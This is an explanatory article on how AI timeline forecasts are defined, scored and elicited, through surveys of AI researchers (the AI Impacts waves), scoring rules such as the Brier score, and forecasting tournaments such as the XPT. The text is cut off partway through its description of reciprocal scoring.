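# Bets and Forecasting Exercises on AI Timelines

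## What an AI timeline is and how a forecast is scored

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches some defined level, such as the ability to do most human work. In late 2026, well-informed people's timelines differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a large panel put artificial general intelligence at 2050.

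Researchers have tried to make beliefs about AI timelines more rigorous through surveys, scored forecasting panels, structured exchanges between people who disagree, prediction markets and personal wagers. Each method needs a description of the event and a probability for it, and most also need a rule for judging that probability once the outcome is known.

### What is supposed to arrive

*Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky introduced the idea in 2016, and forecasters often use a measurable threshold for it, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effect, and means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Detailed definitions of AGI vary widely. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work"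 without specifying which tasks count or how many make "most".

The other two terms come from large surveys of AI researchers. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* is the term used in a parallel question about all occupations instead of all tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reports that the median date in the 2023 survey was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should therefore be able to fill every occupation. At least part of the gap must come from how people react to the wording of the question.

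HLMI also has an older and much weaker definition, which only requires machines to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text, use the term both ways. Readers can therefore mistake a date forecast under one definition for a forecast under the other.

Forecasters who expect fast progress tend to prefer narrower thresholds. The AI Futures Project, a small group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "Automated Coder", which exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its "Superhuman AI Researcher", the 2027 milestone mentioned above, exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Its "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as the top human experts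 at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Two people can give different dates without disagreeing, because they may be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it has a measurable effect on productivity or jobs. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both turn out right. The lag between such stages can be long. American manufacturing took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, although software spreads faster than wiring did, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi adds other events that people mean by "timelines", including the point after which human decisions can no longer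 change the course of things and the point at which AI is visibly in charge.

Unstated conditions cause similar problems. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear whether it was predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Its documentation implied the first, but some of its authors had been assuming the second, which the project has since adopted. The panel's 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

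Forecasts of 2027 and 2050 differ mostly because the forecasters disagree about what will happen, not because they use different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This requires, if anything, less skill than top-expert-dominating AI, though the cost limit and a requirement of commercial availability make it harder to meet. Lifland and colleagues give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The median expert on the institute's panel gives its AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century.

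### A timeline as a curve

Write T for the date on which the event happens. A timeline is the function

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that the event has happened by date t. The curve starts near zero and can only rise. It levels off below 100% if the forecaster thinks that the event may never come. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, and the chance that the event falls between two dates is the difference between the heights of the curve at those dates.

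Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance that it would arrive by January 2035. That leaves a 20% chance that it arrives between those dates and a 20% chance that it arrives later or never. The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90% for the same dates. Halstead thought this was too confident and moved some of the probability later, partly to allow for things the model leaves out.

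Public statements usually reduce all this to a single year, which leaves out much of the forecast. The table shows two invented forecasters who would both answer "2040" if asked for a date.

| Probability that the event has happened | by end of 2029 | by end of 2035 | by end of 2040 | by end of 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2% | 20% | 50% | 97% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 39% | 50% | 70% |

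B assigns ten times as much probability as A does to the event happening within the next three years, and also ten times as much to it happening after 2060. Anyone who has to decide what to do before 2030 needs the probability in the first column, which can't be worked out from the median.

The shape of the curve also fixes how a forecast should move when nothing happens. If the event has not come by date s, and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the probability for a later date t becomes

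(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

Suppose 2029 ends without the event. A's probability for 2040 falls from 50% to 49%. B's falls to 37.5%, and B's median moves to about 2050. B's original curve already implied this shift, so a forecaster whose date moves later as the years pass is not necessarily being inconsistent.

The same arithmetic helps with the panel's 2050. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying through gives 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the unconditional median in the later 2050s. (This treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all, so it is only approximate.)

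A forecast that gives only a year, without a probability, can't be scored. For example, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, spoke in May 2026 of around 2030 or possibly sooner, and by the autumn had moved to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His estimate moved earlier each time.

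### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing about the events.

Suppose three people forecast the same hundred yes-or-no questions, and twenty come true. Anna gives every question a 20% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Ben gives 80% to twenty of the questions, of which sixteen come true, and 5% to the other eighty, of which four do. He is also perfectly calibrated, and he can tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability forecasters call discrimination. Clara sorts the questions into the same two groups as Ben but gives them 60% and 40%. She discriminates as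 well as he does, but her calibration is terrible because the events she gives 40% happen only 5% of the time.

Both abilities matter for AI forecasts. A panel might be well calibrated on a mix of questions about benchmarks, revenue and regulation simply because its members know how often such things happen, and still have no idea which technical advance will come next.

### Two ways to keep score

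A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between the two:

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% always gets 0.25. (Some authors add up the squared distances for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.) Averaged over the hundred questions, Anna scores 0.16, Ben 0.07 and Clara 0.176. Clara's poor calibration costs her more than her considerable knowledge earns, and she finishes behind Anna.

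The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

With the minus sign, lower is again better. Now let one person give 20% and another 50% to the same event.

| | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
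| Forecast of 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Forecast of 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, the 50% forecast does much better if the event happens, and the 20% forecast does better if it doesn't. Their average scores are equal when the true chance of the event is 35% under the Brier score, or about 34% under the logarithmic score. When the true chance is lower, the 20% forecast does better on average.

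A single outcome is weak evidence of which of the two forecasters was better, since an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. Suppose the true chance is 20% on each of a series of independent questions. The person who says 20% then scores 0.09 Brier points better per question, on average, than the person who says 50%, but the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.24. It takes nearly thirty questions for the expected lead to reach two standard errors, and the arrival of AGI is only one question.

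The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%, where much of the argument about short timelines takes place. In August 2026, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, gave a probability of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. By November, the group believed this had happened. If an event occurs, a forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.92 and a logarithmic score of 3.2, while a forecast of 1% gets 0.98 and 4.6. The Brier score barely changes between the two forecasts, but the logarithmic score rises substantially, and it is infinite for a forecast of 0%.

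One way to score a whole timeline is to split it into yearly questions (has the event happened by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on) and score each as it falls due. Until the event happens, every question resolves "no", so the person with the later dates scores better each year, even though that person may turn out to have been badly wrong. If the event has not happened by the end of 2029, A in the first table has a Brier score of 0.0004 on that year's question and B has 0.04. This is some evidence for A's curve, but it is one-sided, because B cannot score better than A until the event happens.

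### Why a proper rule rewards candour

Both scores are *proper*: a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report the probability that he or she really believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let a forecaster believe p and report r. The expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right reflects the uncertainty of the event itself and does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The second term is the penalty for reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, and it is zero only when r equals p. For the logarithmic score, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero also gives r = p.

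Rules that look just as sensible can fail this test. Suppose a tournament penalized forecasters by the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and reports 20% has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Reporting 0% lowers it to 0.2. Forecasters would therefore do best to report 0% for any event they thought unlikely, and readers couldn't tell which of those events they considered impossible.

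People who talk about AI in public have many reasons to give forecasts that differ from what they believe. Hassabis acknowledged that he had meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That may well be a good cause, but it means his dates serve to persuade as well as to predict. A proper scoring rule can counter the incentive to persuade only if the forecaster cares more about the score than about the audience.

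### Deciding what happened

A forecast can be scored only after someone decides whether the event occurred. *Resolution criteria* are the written conditions for deciding this, and even a bold, famous prediction can lack them. Lee (2026), in the Korean essay *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), takes an example from the *State of AI Report 2026*. The report, published by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with nine predictions for the coming year, the last of which is "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his own predictions every autumn with some rigour. He counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, and where a prediction had several conditions, he tested all of them. But he did not define AGI, so he will have no criteria for grading that prediction in a year's time.

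A forecast also needs an outcome that outsiders can observe. The Superhuman AI Researcher has a fairly precise definition, but it depends on which of two imaginary workforces a company would prefer, and no outsider can observe that. The factor of 1.7 from the AI Futures Project's failed forecast has the same weakness. The group derived it from a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models. Two people who had bet on "at least 1.7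 times by November" would now disagree about who had won.

In its AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panel agree that it has. This rule guarantees a verdict, but it means panelists are forecasting the future opinion of a panel, which may lag behind the technology or be swayed by excitement about it. Forecasting platforms usually choose concrete tests that anyone can check. Sarma and colleagues point out that this narrows the target and that narrower targets are easier to hit, so the platforms' dates are probably too early as estimates of AGI in any broader sense.

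### A question that resolves late and once

Good resolution criteria and a proper scoring rule are enough for a forecast of next month's inflation figure, but AI timelines pose problems that better wording cannot solve. The main question may not resolve for decades, and it will resolve only once, which is far too few times to measure anyone's calibration. If AI causes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, a forecaster's reputation or winnings may no longer matter, so anyone who expects that has little reason to care about their score.

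One approach is to survey people and leave their forecasts unscored. Surveys are cheap, can reach thousands of people, and let researchers ask the main question directly. But respondents face no penalty for careless answers, and expertise in building AI doesn't guarantee skill in predicting its timeline. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed AGI forecasts from five groups of experts and forecasters and concluded that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

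Forecasting panels and tournaments score nearer questions instead. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked its panel about AGI and, in the same round, about the longest software task that AI would complete by the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked several groups of forecasters against eighteen months of progress. Such work yields track records within a year or two, but it cannot show by itself that skill on near questions carries over to distant ones. A similar doubt now applies to AI forecasters. They equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats as an open problem how quickly their success decays on other kinds of questions.

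The near-term question may also be a poor proxy for the long-term one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI that the systems can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than projections from benchmarks imply. If he is right, a forecaster could predict the benchmark perfectly and still learn little about when AI will replace the people who do the work.

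The remaining option is to trade on the disagreement, in a market or in a private bet. A stake gives people a reason to say what they believe, and a market price provides a continuously updated probability long before the question resolves. But a bet on 2040 ties up the bettor's money until 2040, and few people will accept that without odds that compensate them for the wait. Sarma and colleagues warn that in the resulting thin markets, a rich participant with an interest in the answer can move the price.

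## Surveys of AI researchers

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, polled his colleagues in 1972 on when they expected human-level machines. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom ran a similar survey about four decades later. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey used the older, weaker definition of HLMI.

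The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has been the main source since 2016. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the survey and has kept its central questions much the same through four waves.

### The four waves

AI Impacts finds its respondents through their publications. In 2016 it invited people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Its December 2024 survey drew on six venues, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at those venues in 2023 and got 2,052 replies. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. It released the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers.

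| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

(AI Impacts' paper on the 2023 wave counts the 2022 date as 2060.)

The median forecast moved 19 years earlier over eight years. If respondents had learned nothing new, the passage of time alone would have pushed it later. The largest shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval. Some of the shift may reflect the change in the sample from authors at two venues to authors at six, since the two groups may hold different views.

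The forecast dates for full automation of labour were much later, but they also moved closer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 wave, put the date for a 50% chance at 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 wave. In the December 2024 wave it was 2098. The 2023 respondents also gave at least a 50% chance to several much smaller achievements by 2028, which is soon enough for anyone to check. One example was an AI building a payment-processing site from scratch.

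### How three answers become a date

The year 2042 is calculated from answers to two kinds of question. AI Impacts asks half its respondents how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, which it calls the fixed-probabilities framing. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years, which it calls the fixed-years framing. For full automation, the last period is 50 years instead of 40. In either framing, a respondent's three answers give three points on that person's timeline curve.

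AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. It needs one because three points do not say what the person thinks about any other year, and because "within 20 years" means a different calendar year in each wave. Its analysts have used the gamma distribution, which starts at zero and can stretch a long way to the right:

F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) ∫₀ᵗ sᵏ⁻¹ e^(−s/θ) ds.

Here t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For each respondent, a computer searches for the k and θ that minimize the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve.

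The raw answers for the 2023 wave appear in Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that AI Impacts hosts. Among people whom AI Impacts asked for years, the median answers on HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Suppose one person had given all three. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years comes close:

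| Years from the survey | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's probability | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Fitted curve | 10% | 50% | 88% |

The curve misses the last point slightly because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. It also gives probabilities that the respondent never stated, such as 24% within 10 years and 81% within 40. Respondents never see these curves, so they can't object to them.

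Most fits are about this good, but some are very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which reduces the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand. This adds little to the squared error because the two probabilities differ by only 0.1. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He replaced the gamma with curves that pass through all three points and was surprised to find that the combined result hardly changed.

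How the individual curves are combined matters more. AI Impacts averages all the curves in each year and finds the year when that average reaches 50%. Suppose three people's curves stand at 5%, 10% and 90% in some year. The average is 35%, far from all three estimates, while the median is 10%. A few people with very short timelines can raise the early part of the average curve, and a few who doubt that the event will ever happen can lower the late part. The effect is extreme for full automation, where Adamczewski's version of the averaged curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Most respondents' curves are close to certainty by 2500, but a minority are near zero, which keeps the average below 80% for centuries more.

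The alternatives also have problems. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities lets a few enormous answers dominate the result. When respondents were asked in how many years full automation would have a 10% chance, the mean answer was about 508,000 and the median was 40. Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric average of the odds, which gives extreme opinions more weight. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric one is about 3.2%. If the lower figure drops to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric one falls to 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric average zero, and many respondents give that answer.

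### Asking for a year or for a probability

The fitted curve above lets us compare the two halves of the sample. Both halves answered the same question about HLMI in the same wave, so their answers should differ only by chance.

| Chance of HLMI | within 10 years | within 20 years | within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked for years (curve fitted to their median answers) | 24% | 50% | 81% |
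| People asked for probabilities (their median answers) | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Respondents asked to name a year put even odds 20 years away, in 2043, while those asked to name a probability put them 40 years away, in 2063. The published date of 2047 depends on AI Impacts' decision to pool the two sets of answers.

Other questions in the survey show the same pattern. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, and the median answer was 50%. It asked others for the year when the chance would reach 50%, and about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier.

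One likely reason is that asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90% assumes it eventually will. A sceptic would have to name an extremely distant year, and may give a less distant one instead. Someone asked for a probability can enter 0, as at least 15% of the people asked about full automation within 50 years did. That would explain the direction of the gap, but it doesn't show which answer is closer to what people believe.

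### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is bigger. Their 50% dates were about 104 years apart in the 2022 wave, 69 in 2023 and 56 in December 2024. The gap also appears in the raw 2023 answers, so curve-fitting did not cause it. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answers were 20 years for machines doing every task and 70 for machines doing every occupation. When it asked for the chance within 20 years, the medians were 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

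Researchers already expected occupations to be automated later than tasks in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that survey's median answers for full automation as 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In the 2023 survey, the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years. Forecasts for occupations have shortened considerably but are still longer than those for tasks.

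It is tempting to explain the difference by the slow spread of technology, or by jobs that people would rather leave to people. AI Impacts closed off both explanations in its definitions. Both questions tell respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Since occupations consist of tasks, a coherent forecaster must then have, for any date t,

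P(all occupations by t) ≥ P(all tasks by t).

The medians run the other way, by a wide margin.

The wording does differ in one respect that could matter. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Could the others have been allowing for war, or for a ban? Treat the two medians for the next 20 years as one person's beliefs. If that person gives HLMI a 30% chance without a disruption, and full automation only a 2% chance overall, the chance of a disruption must be at least

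1 − 0.02/0.30 ≈ 93%.

The order of the questions may explain why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for machines doing every task. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast when particular ones would be automated, including surgeon and truck driver. Someone who has just thought about surgery may see obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. If so, the later dates are better considered, but it is equally possible that a few hard examples made respondents too pessimistic.

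No respondent contradicted themselves outright, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different people. But it assigned people to the questions at random from a large sample, so the two groups should hold the same opinions on average. This suggests that a typical respondent would have given a date decades earlier or later if asked the other question. A person with a settled probability distribution over dates would not do that, because they would use the same distribution to answer any sensible question. Most respondents probably have no such distribution in mind and make up a number when asked, influenced by the wording. Adamczewski allows that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", and there is a good case for that description.

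In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi pointed out that the answers look odd side by side. Taken literally, they describe a world in which AI does everything better than people, including AI research, and then little changes for a couple of human generations. He suspected that respondents were choosing not to think very hard about it. The paper also describes the answers as puzzling, and according to Portfolio, the gap between them in the December 2024 wave still has no clear explanation.

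Some answers in the survey are less fragile. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that it asked about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four versions, and that the 2023 medians were 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. That twofold difference is not trivial, but it is small compared with the fifteenfold gap between 30% and 2%.

### Adamczewski's case against a single year

Tom Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. He takes the median across people instead of the average. In the 2023 wave, this gives full automation a 20% chance of becoming feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. (Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has since attached a wager to the reanalysis.)

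He would rather that nobody quoted the 2073 figure. He advises giving at least two points on the curve, because a single median year hides how unsure the respondents are and how much they disagree. The 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart. The middle half of the individual curves runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. When he plotted the answers on full automation for 2080 and 2100, he found one cluster near zero and another near certainty, with comparatively few people in between.

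He also complains about what happens when AI Impacts publishes two dates and leaves readers to choose. Of twenty works he looked at that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for human-level performance. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations. AI Impacts contributed to this habit. *2022 ai expert survey results* gave the HLMI date as its headline figure and remarked that this "biasedly" left out the answers on full automation.

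Adamczewski says he is very confident that the range of responses should be shown and moderately confident about pooling tasks with occupations, but has very low confidence that the median is better than the average.

The pooling deserves no more confidence than he gives it. Respondents who learned that their answers about tasks and occupations conflicted might change either or both, and nobody has asked them which. An equal-weight blend assumes they would settle halfway between the two. Pooling also inflates the apparent disagreement, because someone in the bottom quarter for 2048 may hold the same views as someone in the top quarter but have been asked about occupations instead of tasks. Still, AI Impacts can't easily object to pooling on principle, since it already combines answers from people asked for years with answers from people asked for probabilities, and those conflict too. A range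 from 2048 to 2103 represents what these researchers said much more faithfully than 2047 alone.

### Who replies, and how hard they think

Other objections would remain even if every question were perfectly worded. Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply. If those who replied gave HLMI an average 50% chance by 2042, the average for everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The extremes are unlikely, but the range shows how much the result depends on the assumption that researchers who did not reply hold similar views to those who did.

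A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate, and would have answered it differently. AI Impacts says that it guards against this by paying respondents, sending reminders and keeping the invitation vague about the topic. It also compared response rates across groups of researchers in 2023 and found most of them similar. The vague invitation is the strongest of these safeguards, because people can't decline over a topic they don't know about. The comparison of groups is weaker, because it can't show whether people with short timelines were more likely to reply.

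The likely biases push the dates in both directions. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may over-represent people who are optimistic about what their field can do, which would make the dates too early. AI Impacts thinks its survey reaches too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples. Those people see unreleased systems, and many expect fast progress, so under-representing them probably makes the dates too late. It also weakens the usual argument for surveys, that they are the widest sample of the people who build the technology. The AI Impacts survey is a very wide sample of people who publish papers about AI, but that group now overlaps less with the people who build the most capable systems.

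*Forecasting AI Progress* (Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 2022) partly tests whether a different team would have got different dates from AI Impacts. In the autumn of 2019, the team contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, some of whom had taken part in the 2016 wave, and 524 replied. Their aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every or almost every human task by 2060, very close to AI Impacts' dates of 2061 and 2059 from the waves before and after. The agreement makes it less likely that AI Impacts' figures were a fluke of one sample. The test is only partial because the team deliberately copied the 2016 sampling method, and Zhang had co-written the paper on that wave. Any bias in who publishes at those conferences, or in who replies, would affect both surveys alike.

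Respondents may also put little effort into their forecasts. AI Impacts pays them for taking part, not for accuracy, and the date questions are mixed with many others, on topics from pop songs to extinction. The median answers are all round numbers (5, 20 and 50 years, or 40, 70 and 100), as expected from rough guesses. More effort might not help much, however. *Thousands of AI Authors* cautions that its respondents are not forecasting experts. Researchers get feedback on training a neural network within days or weeks, but their work gives them none on the probabilities they assign for 2047.

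These objections weaken the dates more than the changes between them. The phrase "every task" presumably affected answers in much the same way in 2022 as in 2024, and over those waves the dates for tasks and for occupations both moved earlier twice. A changing sample could explain some of that, but only if it shifted towards people with shorter timelines each time. More likely, AI researchers as a group have come to expect human-level machines sooner, even though "2042" is a poor summary of when they expect them.

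Newer polls can't extend that series unless they keep its questions. In early October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together, these groups make up about two thirds of respondents. Timelines may have collapsed since December 2024, but this poll can't show that they did. Cybernews asked only about intellectual tasks and set no test of cost, so its AGI is a much easier target than HLMI. The two surveys' percentages also can't be converted into each other, because Cybernews reports shares of respondents while AI Impacts reports probabilities that each respondent assigns.

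## Forecasting panels and tournaments

Tournament organisers reward accuracy and recruit people who have been accurate before, to try to get more careful answers than surveys do. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two such exercises that asked about AGI, a tournament in 2022 and a panel that started in 2025.

### The 2022 tournament

In the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 forecasters answered questions about possible catastrophes for humanity, including several on advanced AI. Hadshar (2023) counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, but a post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year.

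The forecasters went through four stages of deliberation, arguing in teams and revising their numbers. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Without the second reward, forecasters competing on accuracy would do best to keep good arguments private.

For its AGI question, the institute made one man the judge. It asked how likely Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had surveyed AI researchers with Müller, was to affirm by certain dates that AGI exists. Hadshar reports these medians:

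| | People who answered | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Most participants skipped the question. Five domain experts answered it, so their median of 46% for 2050 is the forecast of one person, whose answer was the third-highest.

Naming Bostrom as the judge avoids arguments about definitions, but the answer then depends on him as well as on the technology. He was born in 1973 and will be 77 in 2050. The superforecasters put 54 percentage points of probability between 2050 and 2100, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the question, because he would have to live long enough to give his verdict. Most of them probably took his name to mean informed opinion in general.

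The institute also asked when a single AI system would be able to pass four tests: a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to expose it as a machine, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097.

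After the tournament, the institute surveyed its forecasters again, this time without rewards, and asked for the chance of AGI by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster said 13%. That was lower than the 20.5% chance superforecasters had given that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, even though the new question allowed 20 more years and OpenAI released ChatGPT while the survey was open.

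The new definition of AGI probably explains most of the drop. The sample also changed, since most of the survey's 78 superforecasters had skipped the Bostrom question, but this made little difference on a question that the institute put to both groups in the same words. The superforecasters' median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100 was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The domain experts' answers were much less stable. Five of them gave the growth question 25%, and when 23 answered it their median was 5%.

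The superforecasters gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, but they gave explosive growth (above 15%) less than a 3% chance. Someone who held both views would expect growth to stay below 15% in at least 96% of the cases where AGI arrived. Their AGI forecast was therefore mostly not a forecast of transformative AI in the economic sense.

Each team wrote up its arguments. Forecasters who gave early dates tended to extrapolate from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who gave late dates pointed to some 75 years of failed optimism about AI. Several teams also cited other people's forecasts, and one listed AI Impacts' survey among its evidence. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that earlier dates are more credible because independent methods all moved in the same direction. The methods are not fully independent if the people using one read the results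 of the others.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay a forecaster. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying people to predict each other instead. Their method has three steps:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that have no contact with each other.
2. Each forecaster researches the question and tries to predict the median forecast of the other team.
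3. The organiser pays each forecaster according to the squared distance between that prediction and the other team's actual median. The smaller the distance, the larger the prize.

The organiser never needs the true answer. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and honestly, their best guide to its median is their own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as the Schelling point, the answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

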